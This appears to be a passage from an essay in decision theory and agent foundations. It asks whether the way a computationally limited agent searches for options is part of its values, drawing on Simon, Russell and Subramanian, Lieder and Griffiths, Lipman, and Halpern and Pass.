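# Is the way an agent optimises part of its preferences? Utility functions and limited computation

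## What a utility function leaves open when computation is limited

Decision theory studies how agents choose, where an agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The standard description of an agent consists of its beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its values, expressed as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. For an agent with unlimited computing power, this description is almost complete, because anyone who knew its beliefs and utility function could work out what it would choose, except when several options tied for best.

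Real agents have limited time, memory and computing power, so in a large problem they cannot check every option and need a method for finding a good one. Two agents that value the same outcomes and know the same facts can choose differently because they search differently. Economists, philosophers and researchers in agent foundations (the branch of theoretical AI safety research that studies what agents, values and optimisation are) disagree about where the search method belongs in a description of the agent, including whether it is part of what the agent values.

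An agent's optimisation procedure, or procedure for short, is the method the agent uses to search for an option and pick one, as distinct from the process that trained or built the agent. The word "optimisation" has no settled meaning in agent foundations. *Optimization*, an entry in an online guide to the field, defines it as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, but notes that researchers define it differently. The procedure is whatever happens inside the agent to produce its policy, which is the complete list of what the agent does in each situation. A patient enough observer could record the policy from outside.

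### Exact maximisers

An exact maximiser always picks an option with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome it might lead to by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

P is the option, the x's are its possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and u is the utility function. If utility is money in euros, an even chance of losing 10 or winning 20 has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to 0, so the exact maximiser prefers the even chance.

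The formula rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The theorem applies to an agent whose preferences among gambles meet three conditions. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. Second, if it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it values some mixture of P and R exactly as much as Q. Third, mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two it prefers. For any such agent, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher V. The statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) explains that Savage's conditions determine a single set of probabilities and a utility function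 that is unique except for its scale and zero point, so doubling every utility and adding 5 changes none of the agent's choices.

If two exact maximisers have the same probabilities and the same utility function, each option has the same V for both, so the same option is best for both, however they find it. If several options tie for the top, the two agents may choose differently, but neither does worse by its own standard. *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), by the economist Herbert Simon, gives the example of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain limits on protein, vitamins and calories, given the prices and contents of all foods. The solution is the same whichever algorithm someone uses to compute it. Simon called behaviour "substantively rational" when it suits the agent's goals and circumstances, and observed that this kind of rationality depends on the agent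 only through its goals. He called the quality of the deliberation itself "procedural rationality". In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (1978), he complained that economics had mostly studied the results of choice and neglected the process.

An exact maximiser need not calculate at all. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose but not what happens inside the agent beforehand. The idealised agent is also certain of everything that follows logically from its evidence. If its evidence implies that some act is best, it is already certain of that and needs no procedure to work it out.

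### Why real agents fall short

A bounded agent has too little time, memory or computing power to find the best option every time. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which someone promises you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Your best option is to say "181 and 457". You are able to say this, you want the money, and the answer follows from simple arithmetic that you already accept, but you will almost certainly fail. Your beliefs about the world and your desire for money don't determine whether you guess, start dividing by small primes, or give up.

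The number of options grows quickly with the size of the problem. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that a shopper can form 1,024 bundles from 10 goods, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items. Each further item doubles the count, so 50 goods give more than a thousand trillion bundles. Simon made the same observation about the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A computer could find the best route by listing them all, but beyond a modest number of cities the list is too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Nobody knows such a method for the travelling-salesman problem or for the bag problem below.

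Bossaerts and colleagues reject economists' long-standing reply that people need only behave *as if* they maximised, whatever goes on in their heads. They argue that someone whose choices match those of an exact maximiser on an intractable problem has somehow solved that problem, and calling the model "as if" does not make it easier to solve. This seems right, but a problem is classed as intractable because of its worst cases, and many particular cases are easy. A bounded agent can therefore match an exact maximiser in many situations without matching it in all of them.

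An agent's beliefs and utility function rank its options even when it cannot find the best one. But this ranking does not settle which option the agent chooses, because the agent never has the whole ranking available. Simon's formal model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) separates the options open to an agent from the smaller set it considers. Which options the agent considers, and in what order, depends on the procedure it uses to choose.

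### One bag, four agents

Suppose a bag can hold a weight of 10, and there are four items to choose from. Item A has weight 6 and value 9. Items B and C each have weight 5 and value 7. Item D has weight 8 and value 10. Items can't be split, and utility is the total value of the items in the bag. The four items make 16 possible bundles, counting the empty one, and only six fit.

| Bundle | Weight | Utility |
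|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| A | 6 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 10 |
| B and C | 10 | 14 |

Four agents fill the bag. They all have this utility function and know the weights, the values and the limit.

One agent adds items in order of value per unit of weight, skipping any that no longer fit. The ratio is 9/6, or 1.5, for A; 7/5, or 1.4, for B and C; and 10/8, or 1.25, for D. The agent therefore adds A first, which leaves room for a weight of 4. Every other item weighs more than that, so the agent stops with a utility of 9.

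Another agent adds the most valuable item first. D goes in, room for 2 remains, and this agent ends with 10.

An agent that checks every bundle finds B and C and ends with 14. In a problem this small, it does what an exact maximiser would do. With 50 items, checking every bundle would take far too long.

The remaining agent is a satisficer, which takes the first option it finds that meets a set standard. Suppose its standard is a utility of at least 9. The bundles that meet it are A alone, D alone, and B with C. If the list gives the single items in alphabetical order and then the pairs, the satisficer takes A. If D comes first, it takes D, and if the pairs come before the single items, it takes B and C. The satisficer can therefore make the same choice as any of the other three agents, depending on the list, so predicting its choice requires knowing the search order as well as the standard.

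A single choice can also fail to show how the agents differ. If the bag holds 11 instead of 10, the agent that goes by value per weight adds A and then B, for a utility of 16, which is the maximum possible. The agent that checks everything chooses the same items. Their policies still differ, because a policy covers every bag and the two agents choose differently when the bag holds 10.

Simon introduced satisficing in his 1955 paper to describe how people cope with limited computation. An option is satisfactory if it meets a standard, which he called an aspiration level. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position in chess allow about 10²⁴ variations, but that a player looking for a clearly won position, rather than the best one, could examine fewer than 100. A player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate.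 Simon admitted that this makes the player hard to predict, because nobody had a theory of the order in which players examine moves. When someone sells a house, by contrast, the buyers arrive in an order the seller does not control, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a definite meaning.

A seller who would settle for $15,000 still prefers $25,000 to $16,000, so dividing offers only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory seems to misstate what she wants. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, so that she never gets to compare the two, and that the division may be a serviceable approximation to a richer scale of value. He also showed how she could derive a standard for accepting offers. Suppose she must sell by the last day, when she expects an offer of $10,000 or $20,000 with equal chance. Waiting for that day is worth $15,000 on average, so on the day before she should accept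 only offers above $15,000. If the same two offers are possible on that earlier day, reaching it unsold is worth $17,500, which becomes her standard the day before that. This standard follows entirely from her utility function and her beliefs, but computing it requires nearly complete knowledge of the offers to come. A seller without that knowledge, Simon thought, starts high and adjusts the price as offers arrive, and two sellers with the same wants may adjust differently.

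Real people differ in how they search for solutions to bag problems. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave twenty people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt, and paid them according to how close they came to the best possible value. Participants found the best bundle in 37.4% of attempts, ranging from about 6% for the weakest participant to about 56% for the strongest. Most began roughly as the value-per-weight agent does and then swapped items in and out. The number of items they were willing to swap at once helped to explain who succeeded on the harder problems. The differences had little effect on the value participants achieved, since the average submission reached 97.4% of the best value, against 85.3% for a bag filled at random.

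They also did not behave like simple satisficers. They kept searching well after the average gain from searching had fallen to zero, but they rarely used all the time available, whereas someone with an unreachable standard would have. The experiment is less controlled than the imaginary bag, because the participants' utility functions may have differed. Everyone was offered the same payment, but some may have minded the effort more than others, or enjoyed the puzzle.

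### Other reasons for choosing differently

Neither ties nor attitudes to risk can explain the different choices in the imaginary case. The values 9, 10 and 14 are all different, so there is no tie. (In the larger bag, A with B and A with C are both worth 16, so two exact maximisers could choose differently.) Simon listed several classical rules of choice, including one that maximises the expected pay-off and a cautious one that maximises the worst possible pay-off. Agents with the same utility function but different rules can disagree about a gamble even if both have unlimited computing power. But every option in the bag has one certain outcome, so the two rules rank the options in the same way.

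In one sense, the value-per-weight agent lacks a belief that the exhaustive agent has, namely that B and C together fit and are worth 14. But this belief is a piece of arithmetic that follows from what the agent already knows, and standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage worried that his own theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. If unfinished arithmetic does count as a difference in belief, that difference arises because the two agents followed different procedures.

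Goals that contain the word "I" or "me" also cause confusion. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, imagined two copies of one program in a shared environment, each with a goal like "gain resources". Each copy pushes the world towards states in which it holds the resources itself. If a utility function is a function from states of the world to numbers, the copies have different utility functions even though their code is identical. Robert Miles, in a comment on the post, attributed this to the words "me" and "I", because the goal does not assign a number to every state of the world until someone specifies which agent is running the code. Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, argued that the code need not refer to itself, since two identical worms in different places would also have different utility functions. A third replied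 that, on Skalse's definitions, such worms would pursue the same utility function by different actions. The reply is right if the worms push towards there being less food in the world, but if each pushes towards its own full stomach, Miles's explanation applies again.

Skalse's two agents share a program but have different utility functions, while the reverse is true of the bag-fillers. Describing the outcomes without pronouns resolves his case, because "Alice has the money" and "Bob has the money" are different outcomes, which the copies rank differently in the ordinary way. The bag example doesn't need this rewording, because total value is the same quantity whoever packs the bag.

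### Predicting, valuing and delegating

The remaining difference is one of procedure. How much it matters depends on whether one wants to predict what the agent will do, to know what it values, or to know what it would have to write down so that someone else, or a successor, could act on its behalf.

No one seriously disputes that predicting what an agent will do requires knowing the procedure it uses to optimise. If we know only that the agent likes full bags, we can't tell whether it will end up with 9, 10 or 14.

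The question of value is harder, partly because the bag example stipulates what the agent values, whereas we aren't told what real agents value. *Values*, another entry in the guide to agent foundations, treats the utility function as an idealisation and expects most things that could be called agents to represent their values in some other form. It also notes that an agent can care about its own internal states, as people care about pain. An agent may therefore also care about what happens inside it while it decides, in which case the total value in the bag would not capture everything it wants. One can also ask whether the value-per-weight agent exactly maximises some stranger utility function, or whether it would switch to B and C if it had more time.

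The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic are the standard by which a sum is right or wrong, but they don't describe how children add, and a teacher wouldn't offer them as advice. In the same way, total value might be the standard by which all four agents do well or badly, even though it doesn't describe how any of them packs. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes the disputed point, that an agent's values can be separated from its way of deciding as clearly as the rules of addition can be separated from a pupil's way of adding. Those rules don't depend on any particular pupil, while an agent's values have no source outside the agent.

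Delegation makes the problem practical. Suppose the value-per-weight agent sends a friend to fill the bag. If the agent cares only about total value, a note with the weights, the values and the words "as much value as possible" is enough, and the agent should be pleased when the friend returns with B and C. But the friend's computation is limited too, and with 40,000 items the friend would need a search method, which the note doesn't include. And if the agent wanted the bag packed *its* way, the note leaves out something the agent cared about.

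There are four views of how an agent's decision procedure relates to its values, with different consequences for delegation. The first is that the procedure is only a means, so all four bag-fillers value the same thing and a delegate may replace one procedure with a better one. The second is that values are about outcomes, but an agent can also have preferences about how it decides, which a delegate must respect like any others. Some writers hold the stronger view that a bounded agent's values consist partly of its way of deciding, so they would be incomplete without it. The fourth view is that no fact inside the agent separates its values from its procedure, and the observer draws the line wherever is useful.

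## The view that the procedure is only a means to what the agent values

On the view that separates values from procedures, an agent can change how it searches without changing what it values, just as a carpenter who swaps a handsaw for a power saw still wants the same table. One procedure is better than another if the agent does better by its utility function when using it. Checking every bundle works well with four items to pack and badly with 50, but a full bag is worth the same to the agent in both cases.

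The view fits how people treat their own oversights. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who walks along a highway because it doesn't occur to her to take a nicer route through the park. She would prefer the park, so she has made a mistake by her own standard. If her way of searching were part of what she valued, it would be harder to say what the mistake was. The view also explains how someone can brush her teeth out of habit and compare mortgages with a spreadsheet without seeming to change her values. According to the textbook, habits, instincts and rules of thumb may be efficient ways of maximising expected utility, and a musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each note would probably ruin the performance.

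### Bounded optimality

To judge procedures as tools, one needs a definition of the best procedure that takes the machine into account. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed one as a foundation for artificial intelligence research. They picture an agent that receives observations from an environment and responds with actions. A policy f, which they call an agent function, gives an action for every possible history of observations. Running f in an environment E produces a history of the environment's states, effects(f, E), and a utility function U assigns that history a number. The value of the policy in that environment is

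V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

If the agent might face any of several environments, V(f, Env) is the average value over the whole class Env, with each environment weighted by its probability. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all policies:

f_opt = argmax V(f, Env), over all policies f

Here "argmax" means the choice with the highest value. The choice ranges over every policy, including those no computer could carry out. In tournament chess, a program could in principle find the right move by searching every line of play to the end, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. The perfectly rational policy finds the right move before the clock runs out, but no real program has that policy.

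A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, Env), over all programs l that machine M can run

V(l, M, Env) is the value of the policy that results from running program l on machine M in environment Env. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given population of chess grandmasters under tournament rules, so some program on that machine meets the standard, although nobody knows which. The formula needs no separate penalty for slow thinking, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs and a late action leads to a worse history.

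Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that scans the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The correct bin is worth 1 and a wrong bin 0. The machine can also reject a letter, which is worth at least as much as missorting it. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and when the next one comes, the machine must act on its best answer so far. Neural networks that take longer read addresses more accurately, so the designer has to decide which networks to run and in what order. Russell and Subramanian simulated a choice among 40 networks and computed the best sequence. At about six letters a minute, that sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Running a quick network before a slower one gives the machine an answer to act on if the next letter comes early.

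The best program can be calculated from the utility function, the machine and the environments. Two post offices that value a correctly sorted letter equally may need different programs because one has a faster chip or a steadier flow of mail. Someone who already knows the utility function, the machine and the environments learns nothing more about values by reading the program.

This framework assumes that values are separate from procedures and doesn't try to prove it. U depends only on the states of the environment, which don't include the agent's internal states, so how the agent reaches a decision matters only through the results. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not contain a copy of it. Treating it as external is reasonable for a mail sorter, whose owner decides what a sorted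 letter is worth, but needs a separate argument for a person.

### Almost the best program

The strictly best program is usually hard to find, and a small change in the machine may change which program it is. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists compare algorithms. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

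V*(l, kM, n, Env) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, Env), for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀

In this formula n measures how complex an environment is, V* is the program's worst result in environments of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. The formula means that the program does at least as well as any rival in all sufficiently complex environments if its machine is faster by a constant factor. A bag-filler that must check every bundle before answering fails this test when it has only as much time as the value-per-weight rule needs. Each extra item doubles its work, so a machine a thousand times faster lets it handle only about ten more items.

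Russell and Subramanian also constructed a single program that meets the looser standard under many kinds of time pressure, as long as the time pressure doesn't change the ranking of actions. The program runs a procedure suited to a very short deadline, then one suited to a deadline twice as long, and keeps doubling. In their simple model, running the program on a machine four times as fast makes up for the time spent on the early procedures. The program also needs either a signal that time is up or an aspiration level like Simon's to determine when it stops. The construction fits the separation view well because the ranking of actions stays fixed while the deadlines vary.

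### Biases as economical thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied bounded optimality to human psychology. They define the best heuristic (a simple rule for reaching a judgement or decision) for a given brain and environment as

h* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] ), over all heuristics h that the brain can execute

E is the expected value. The cost is what the person loses by not having that time and attention for later decisions, so it reduces the same lifetime utility that the result contributes to. Someone may also dislike mental effort for its own sake, but that is separate from this cost. The researcher specifies the problem, assumes a set of mental operations and their costs, derives the best heuristic, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

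Many apparent biases look sensible on this account. People's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to their first guess, an effect called anchoring. If each adjustment takes time, it can be best to stop before the error has gone. Another example is probability matching. Suppose one button pays off 70% of the time and another 30%. Always pressing the first wins 70% of the time, but people often press the two in roughly those proportions, which wins only 58% of the time. They might enjoy variety, but Lieder and Griffiths describe another explanation, from Vul and colleagues, in which a person imagines the outcome before each choice and picks whichever option wins in imagination. Imagining a single trial produces probability matching, and is optimal when carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as imagining it. Higher stakes justify more trials, and experiments have found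 that people do shift towards the better option as the payments rise, although people with a mild taste for variety would also do this.

A heuristic that researchers derived before looking for it in people is better evidence. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best strategy for choosing among several gambles with hidden payoffs. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the search produced a new strategy, which was to look only at what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically in the problems for which it was best. Their apparent neglect of the other payoffs therefore doesn't show that they were indifferent to them.

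### Ties and the weighting of environments

The claim that the best procedure follows from the utility function, the machine and the environments is too strong if several procedures are equally good. An example from Russell and Subramanian shows how easily such ties arise. An agent has a quick procedure that takes 2 seconds, a medium one that takes 5 and a slow one that takes 7. Acting on their answers has an expected utility of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has finished. The table gives the expected utility of five programs with this deadline and with one that may fall at any moment in the first 20 seconds.

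| Program | Deadline within 10 seconds | Deadline within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Medium, then slow | 0.25 | 0.455 |

With deadlines within 10 seconds, the medium procedure meets the deadline half the time, so running it alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent runs the quick procedure first, the medium one finishes at 7 seconds. The agent then has only the quick answer half the time and the medium answer 30% of the time, which is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, also 0.25. No other program does better. But if the deadline falls at 3 seconds, running only the medium procedure gives no answer, while running the quick one first gives the quick answer. If it falls at 6 seconds, running only the medium procedure gives the better answer.

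A defender of separation can treat this as a tie, like one between two options for an exact maximiser. This reply seems right about values, but it weakens the claim, because the utility function, the machine and the environments determine only a set of best programs. Predicting what the agent will do also requires knowing which of them it runs. The asymptotic standard makes the set larger.

The table also shows that the ranking depends on the environments. The slow procedure alone is worse than the medium one when deadlines fall within 10 seconds and better when they fall within 20. Running the medium procedure and then the slow one is best in both cases, so a single program sometimes suits several sets of environments, but no program suits them all. If the deadline always falls at 8 seconds, for example, the agent should start the slow procedure at once. In the extreme case, the class contains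 a single problem, such as the £100 bet on prime factors. The best program then prints the two factors without doing any arithmetic, and is useless for almost any other number.

If the weights on environments are the agent's own probabilities, they belong to its beliefs, which the standard description of an agent already includes. But in Russell and Subramanian's framework, the designer chooses the weights. Lieder and Griffiths let them reflect whatever information a person has gained from experience and from evolution, since no one can adapt to an environment that has left no trace. A person's procedures may therefore suit surroundings that she has left, or that only her ancestors knew, and the weights that explain those procedures need not match her current beliefs.

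### Agents that fall short

Real agents seldom run the best program. In the planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and their planning steps matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. In simple visual judgements, people gathered more evidence than was worth the time. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to say how close people come to the best use of their resources.

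People's failure to meet a standard doesn't show that the standard is wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison, a pupil who adds badly is still doing addition. Likewise, someone who plans badly may have exactly the goals she seems to have. Lieder and Griffiths offer a reason why bad procedures survive. Evolution and learning improve a mental mechanism only where the improvement affects performance, so if many mechanisms do almost equally well, neither process pushes people towards the best one. The bag-filling experiment fits this explanation, since participants usually missed the best bundle but lost little value as a result.

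A greater danger is that, with enough freedom to choose the assumed mental limits, researchers could make almost any behaviour count as the best available. If a prediction fails, they may revise the limits to fit. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the problem and want researchers to measure limits independently, for example by testing working memory, but in practice researchers often estimate them by fitting models to behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a tool for building precise models of the mind, which is a more modest claim than that people are resource-rational.

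### Deciding how to decide

If finding the best action takes too much computation, finding the best procedure probably does too. Someone at a fork in the road could stop to work out whether left or right is better. If working it out takes any effort, she would do better to take the better turn without calculating, but she doesn't know which one that is. She could consider whether the calculation is worth the effort, but that also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to consider it. John Conlisk emphasised this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), according to *Cognitive Economics*, which adds that working out how long to spend on a decision is almost always harder than the decision itself. Savage suspected, but could not prove, that allowing for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox.

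Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argued that the regress is harmless. Suppose an agent can choose between $100 and a prize that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so Lipman treats that as uncertain, even though one of the two possibilities is logically impossible. The agent can also test the number. It may not know how long the test takes or whether its calculator can handle it, so it can also look for a better method in a book. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which creates further options for resolving it.

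Lipman asked whether this expansion ever produces a complete set of options O, such that

O = Options(Uncertainty(O))

In a complete set, every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about its options is already one of the options. Adding levels one at a time, even without end, does not generally produce a complete set. A procedure that started with a computation about the first level, continued with one about the second, and so on forever would belong to no finite level. Lipman therefore extended the sequence past all the finite levels, using the infinite ordinals of set theory. He proved that the expansion eventually stops if there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The agent then takes the option that seems best to it, and there is no higher level at which it still has to choose.

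In Lipman's proof, the economist who models the agent works through the levels, not the agent. The proof shows that a complete set exists but not how to construct it. The option that seems best to the agent may also be a poor one, so the result doesn't imply that a bounded agent runs the bounded-optimal program.

Lipman concluded that economists should model what limited agents perceive and then assume that they choose what seems best, without postulating a special "boundedly rational" procedure. This would leave the utility function unchanged and explain differences between agents by their perceptions. But perceptions depend on how an agent searches. Lipman imagines an agent with 45,000 strategies, listed in rows, in which the second is always better than the first. The agent will probably notice this, but might miss it if the better strategy were in row 20,000. What the satisficer notices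 likewise depends on how it searches its list of bundles, so explaining its choices by its perceptions still relies on a search procedure.

A simpler reply to the regress is that the agent need not choose its own procedure. Russell and Subramanian leave the choice to a designer, who does the computing in advance, so the agent only has to run the program. Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good procedures for most human decisions. For simple agents like the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian give practical methods for finding the best sequence, and they prove that a learning process can come close to it with high probability. Nobody can identify the best program for chess, but the utility function still defines which program that is, and a designer who fails to find it only gives the agent a worse one. The regress is therefore a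 serious problem for the claim that agents choose their procedures optimally, but much less of a problem for the claim that procedures are means.

### Whose ends the procedure serves

A procedure that comes from a designer or from evolution need not be a good means to the agent's own ends. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, whatever the agent wants. Lieder and Griffiths expect people to reason with little effort and poor accuracy about subjects such as astronomy or philosophy, because errors there have little effect on survival or on the rewards people learn from. Someone who cares a great deal about astronomy may therefore have inherited poor procedures for thinking about it. She can still regard them as defects and look for better ones, as we would expect on the separation view, but her procedures do not follow from her utility function.

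An agent's designer can also choose its values, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that some utility functions make decisions easier. An agent that values obeying orders, copying its peers or carrying out its earlier plans can often find its best option with very little thought. A designer who cares only about results might therefore build an agent that cares about keeping to its plans. Although keeping to plans is only a means for the designer, the agent itself values it. A delegate who dropped the plan whenever a slightly better option appeared would therefore be acting against the agent's wishes.

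## The view that agents have preferences about how they decide

An agent that values keeping to its plans cares about how it decides as well as what it gets. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows this, because it doesn't restrict what may count as an outcome. Someone who thinks agents have preferences about how they decide can keep the standard description of an agent and include the agent's own thinking in the description of each outcome.

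Thinking can matter to an agent because it uses time or other resources, or because the agent cares about how it decides for its own sake. The exhaustive bag-filler might prefer a bag worth 14 after a second's thought to the same bag after an hour's. A person who refuses to look up crossword answers wants to reach the solution in a particular way. A utility function can represent both preferences in much the same way, but a delegate would have to treat them differently.

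### Paying for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game. You see a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or give up. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up wins $1. Standard game theory ignores the effort of computation, so the best choice under it is to work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would take the dollar if the number were long enough.

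In Halpern and Pass's model, a player chooses a Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine chooses the action. Each machine has a complexity on each input. Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the trouble of finding a new program to replace the old one. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, apply the model to a single agent. The expected utility of a machine M is

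EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)), summed over all s and t

Here s is the state of the world, t is the information the agent receives, M(s, t) is the machine's action and C(M, s, t) is its complexity. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, slow thinking matters only because late actions have worse results. In this formula, complexity is a separate argument of the utility function, so an agent can prefer the faster of two programs even if they give the same answer and there is no deadline.

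Like Lipman, Halpern and Pass let the agent be unsure about arithmetic. They include "impossible" states of the world, in which a prime number is not prime or a program halts at the wrong time. An agent can then be two-thirds sure that a program will answer correctly, and weigh that chance like any other. But they assume that working out which machine is best does not lower the agent's utility. They think this is reasonable for players with enough experience of the machines, and the assumption lets them avoid the regress of deciding how to decide.

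### Why counting rounds may not be worth it

Their best-known application is to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets −3. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Suppose the same two people play N rounds, and both know N. In the last round they should both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they should defect then too, and so on back to the first round. Defecting throughout is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But in experiments people often cooperate for the whole game, and do far better as a result.

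Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If computation is free, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. To do that, a player must keep track of the rounds. Tit-for-tat needs no memory, because each player sees the other's last move.

Halpern and Pass therefore charge at least α for using memory. They also discount later rounds, multiplying the payoff in round m by δ to the power m, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. Defecting in the last round gains 2δᴺ, so keeping count is not worth the charge if

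α ≥ 2δᴺ

With δ = 0.9, a charge of about 1.18 is just enough in a game of 5 rounds. In a game of 20 rounds, 0.25 is enough, although cooperating throughout is worth about 23.7 to each player. In a game of 50 rounds, a charge as low as about 0.01 is enough.

Defecting earlier, without counting, would save the charge but provoke retaliation. A player who defects in round k, before the last, gains 2δᵏ and then loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹. With δ = 0.9, the player loses at least 5.4 for every 2 gained. In a game of more than two rounds, a machine that defects at random is at least as likely to start too early as to start in the last round, and the expected loss outweighs the expected gain whenever δ is above 0.5. Two players who both use tit-for-tat are therefore in equilibrium.

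This explanation needs independent evidence for the penalty it assumes, because Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a large enough penalty on every alternative would justify any strategy that a machine can carry out. They suggest giving players a counter that displays the number of rounds left. If the players then behaved differently, that would suggest that remembering the round number had carried a penalty. Halpern and Pass note that competitive swimmers already use counters to show how many laps remain.

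### When randomising has a price

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. Halpern and Pass consider a version in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each player subtracts the complexity of the machine that chooses their move, which is 1 for a fixed move and 2 for a random one. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move scores at least as well on average as any random mixture, and its complexity is 1 lower, so neither player randomises in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so this version has no equilibrium.

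Making the first 10,000 steps of computation free does not solve the problem. A program that randomises by tossing fair coins cannot choose among three moves with exactly equal probability in a limited number of tosses, because T tosses have 2ᵀ equally likely outcomes and 2ᵀ is not divisible by 3. The program could toss twice, assign one move to each of three outcomes and start again on the fourth, but then it might have to continue past the free steps. If it stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, the players come very close to an equilibrium but do not reach one. Halpern and Pass prove that free randomisation is enough to guarantee an equilibrium if the game has finitely many basic machines and inputs and its payoffs are computable.

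The players in both versions care equally about winning. An adviser who knew only that would recommend giving each move an equal chance, which is bad advice for someone who finds randomising burdensome. This supports including that burden in a model of what the player will do, but it doesn't show that the player values playing predictably.

### Staying with the old plan

Halpern and Pass explain several supposed biases in the same way. When Harvard University offered its professors new health-care plans, newly arrived professors were much more likely to choose one than professors already enrolled in an older plan were to switch. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported this and called such attachment to an existing option "status quo bias". One explanation they suggested is that people decide whether a careful comparison is worth making.

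In Halpern and Pass's model of this explanation, the machine decides how many plans to analyse. Each analysis has a cost, and the agent may choose only a plan it has analysed or its existing plan, which it knows from experience. Suppose a new plan is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70, and analysing it costs 5. A professor whose present plan is worth 65 has an even chance of gaining 5 by switching. The analysis is therefore worth 2.5 to her on average, less than it costs, so she keeps her plan. A new colleague with no plan can expect 60 from the same analysis, so it is worthwhile. The two professors may act differently in this way even if they agree about what makes a good plan and find analysis equally tiresome. Samuelson and Zeckhauser sometimes found a stronger bias when there were more alternatives. The model reproduces this if the analysis has a set-up cost that rises with the number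 of alternatives.

A small penalty for taking in evidence can also make first impressions decisive. Suppose someone must guess which of two equally likely claims is true. A correct guess is worth 1, each piece of evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and reading a piece subtracts 0.1. Guessing without evidence is worth 0.5 on average, and reading one piece first raises this to 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6. Reading three pieces and going with the majority would be right 78.4% of the time, but the penalty of 0.3 would reduce its value to 0.484. The best policy is to read one piece and ignore the rest. Two people who start with different opinions may stop reading at different points in the same sequence of evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

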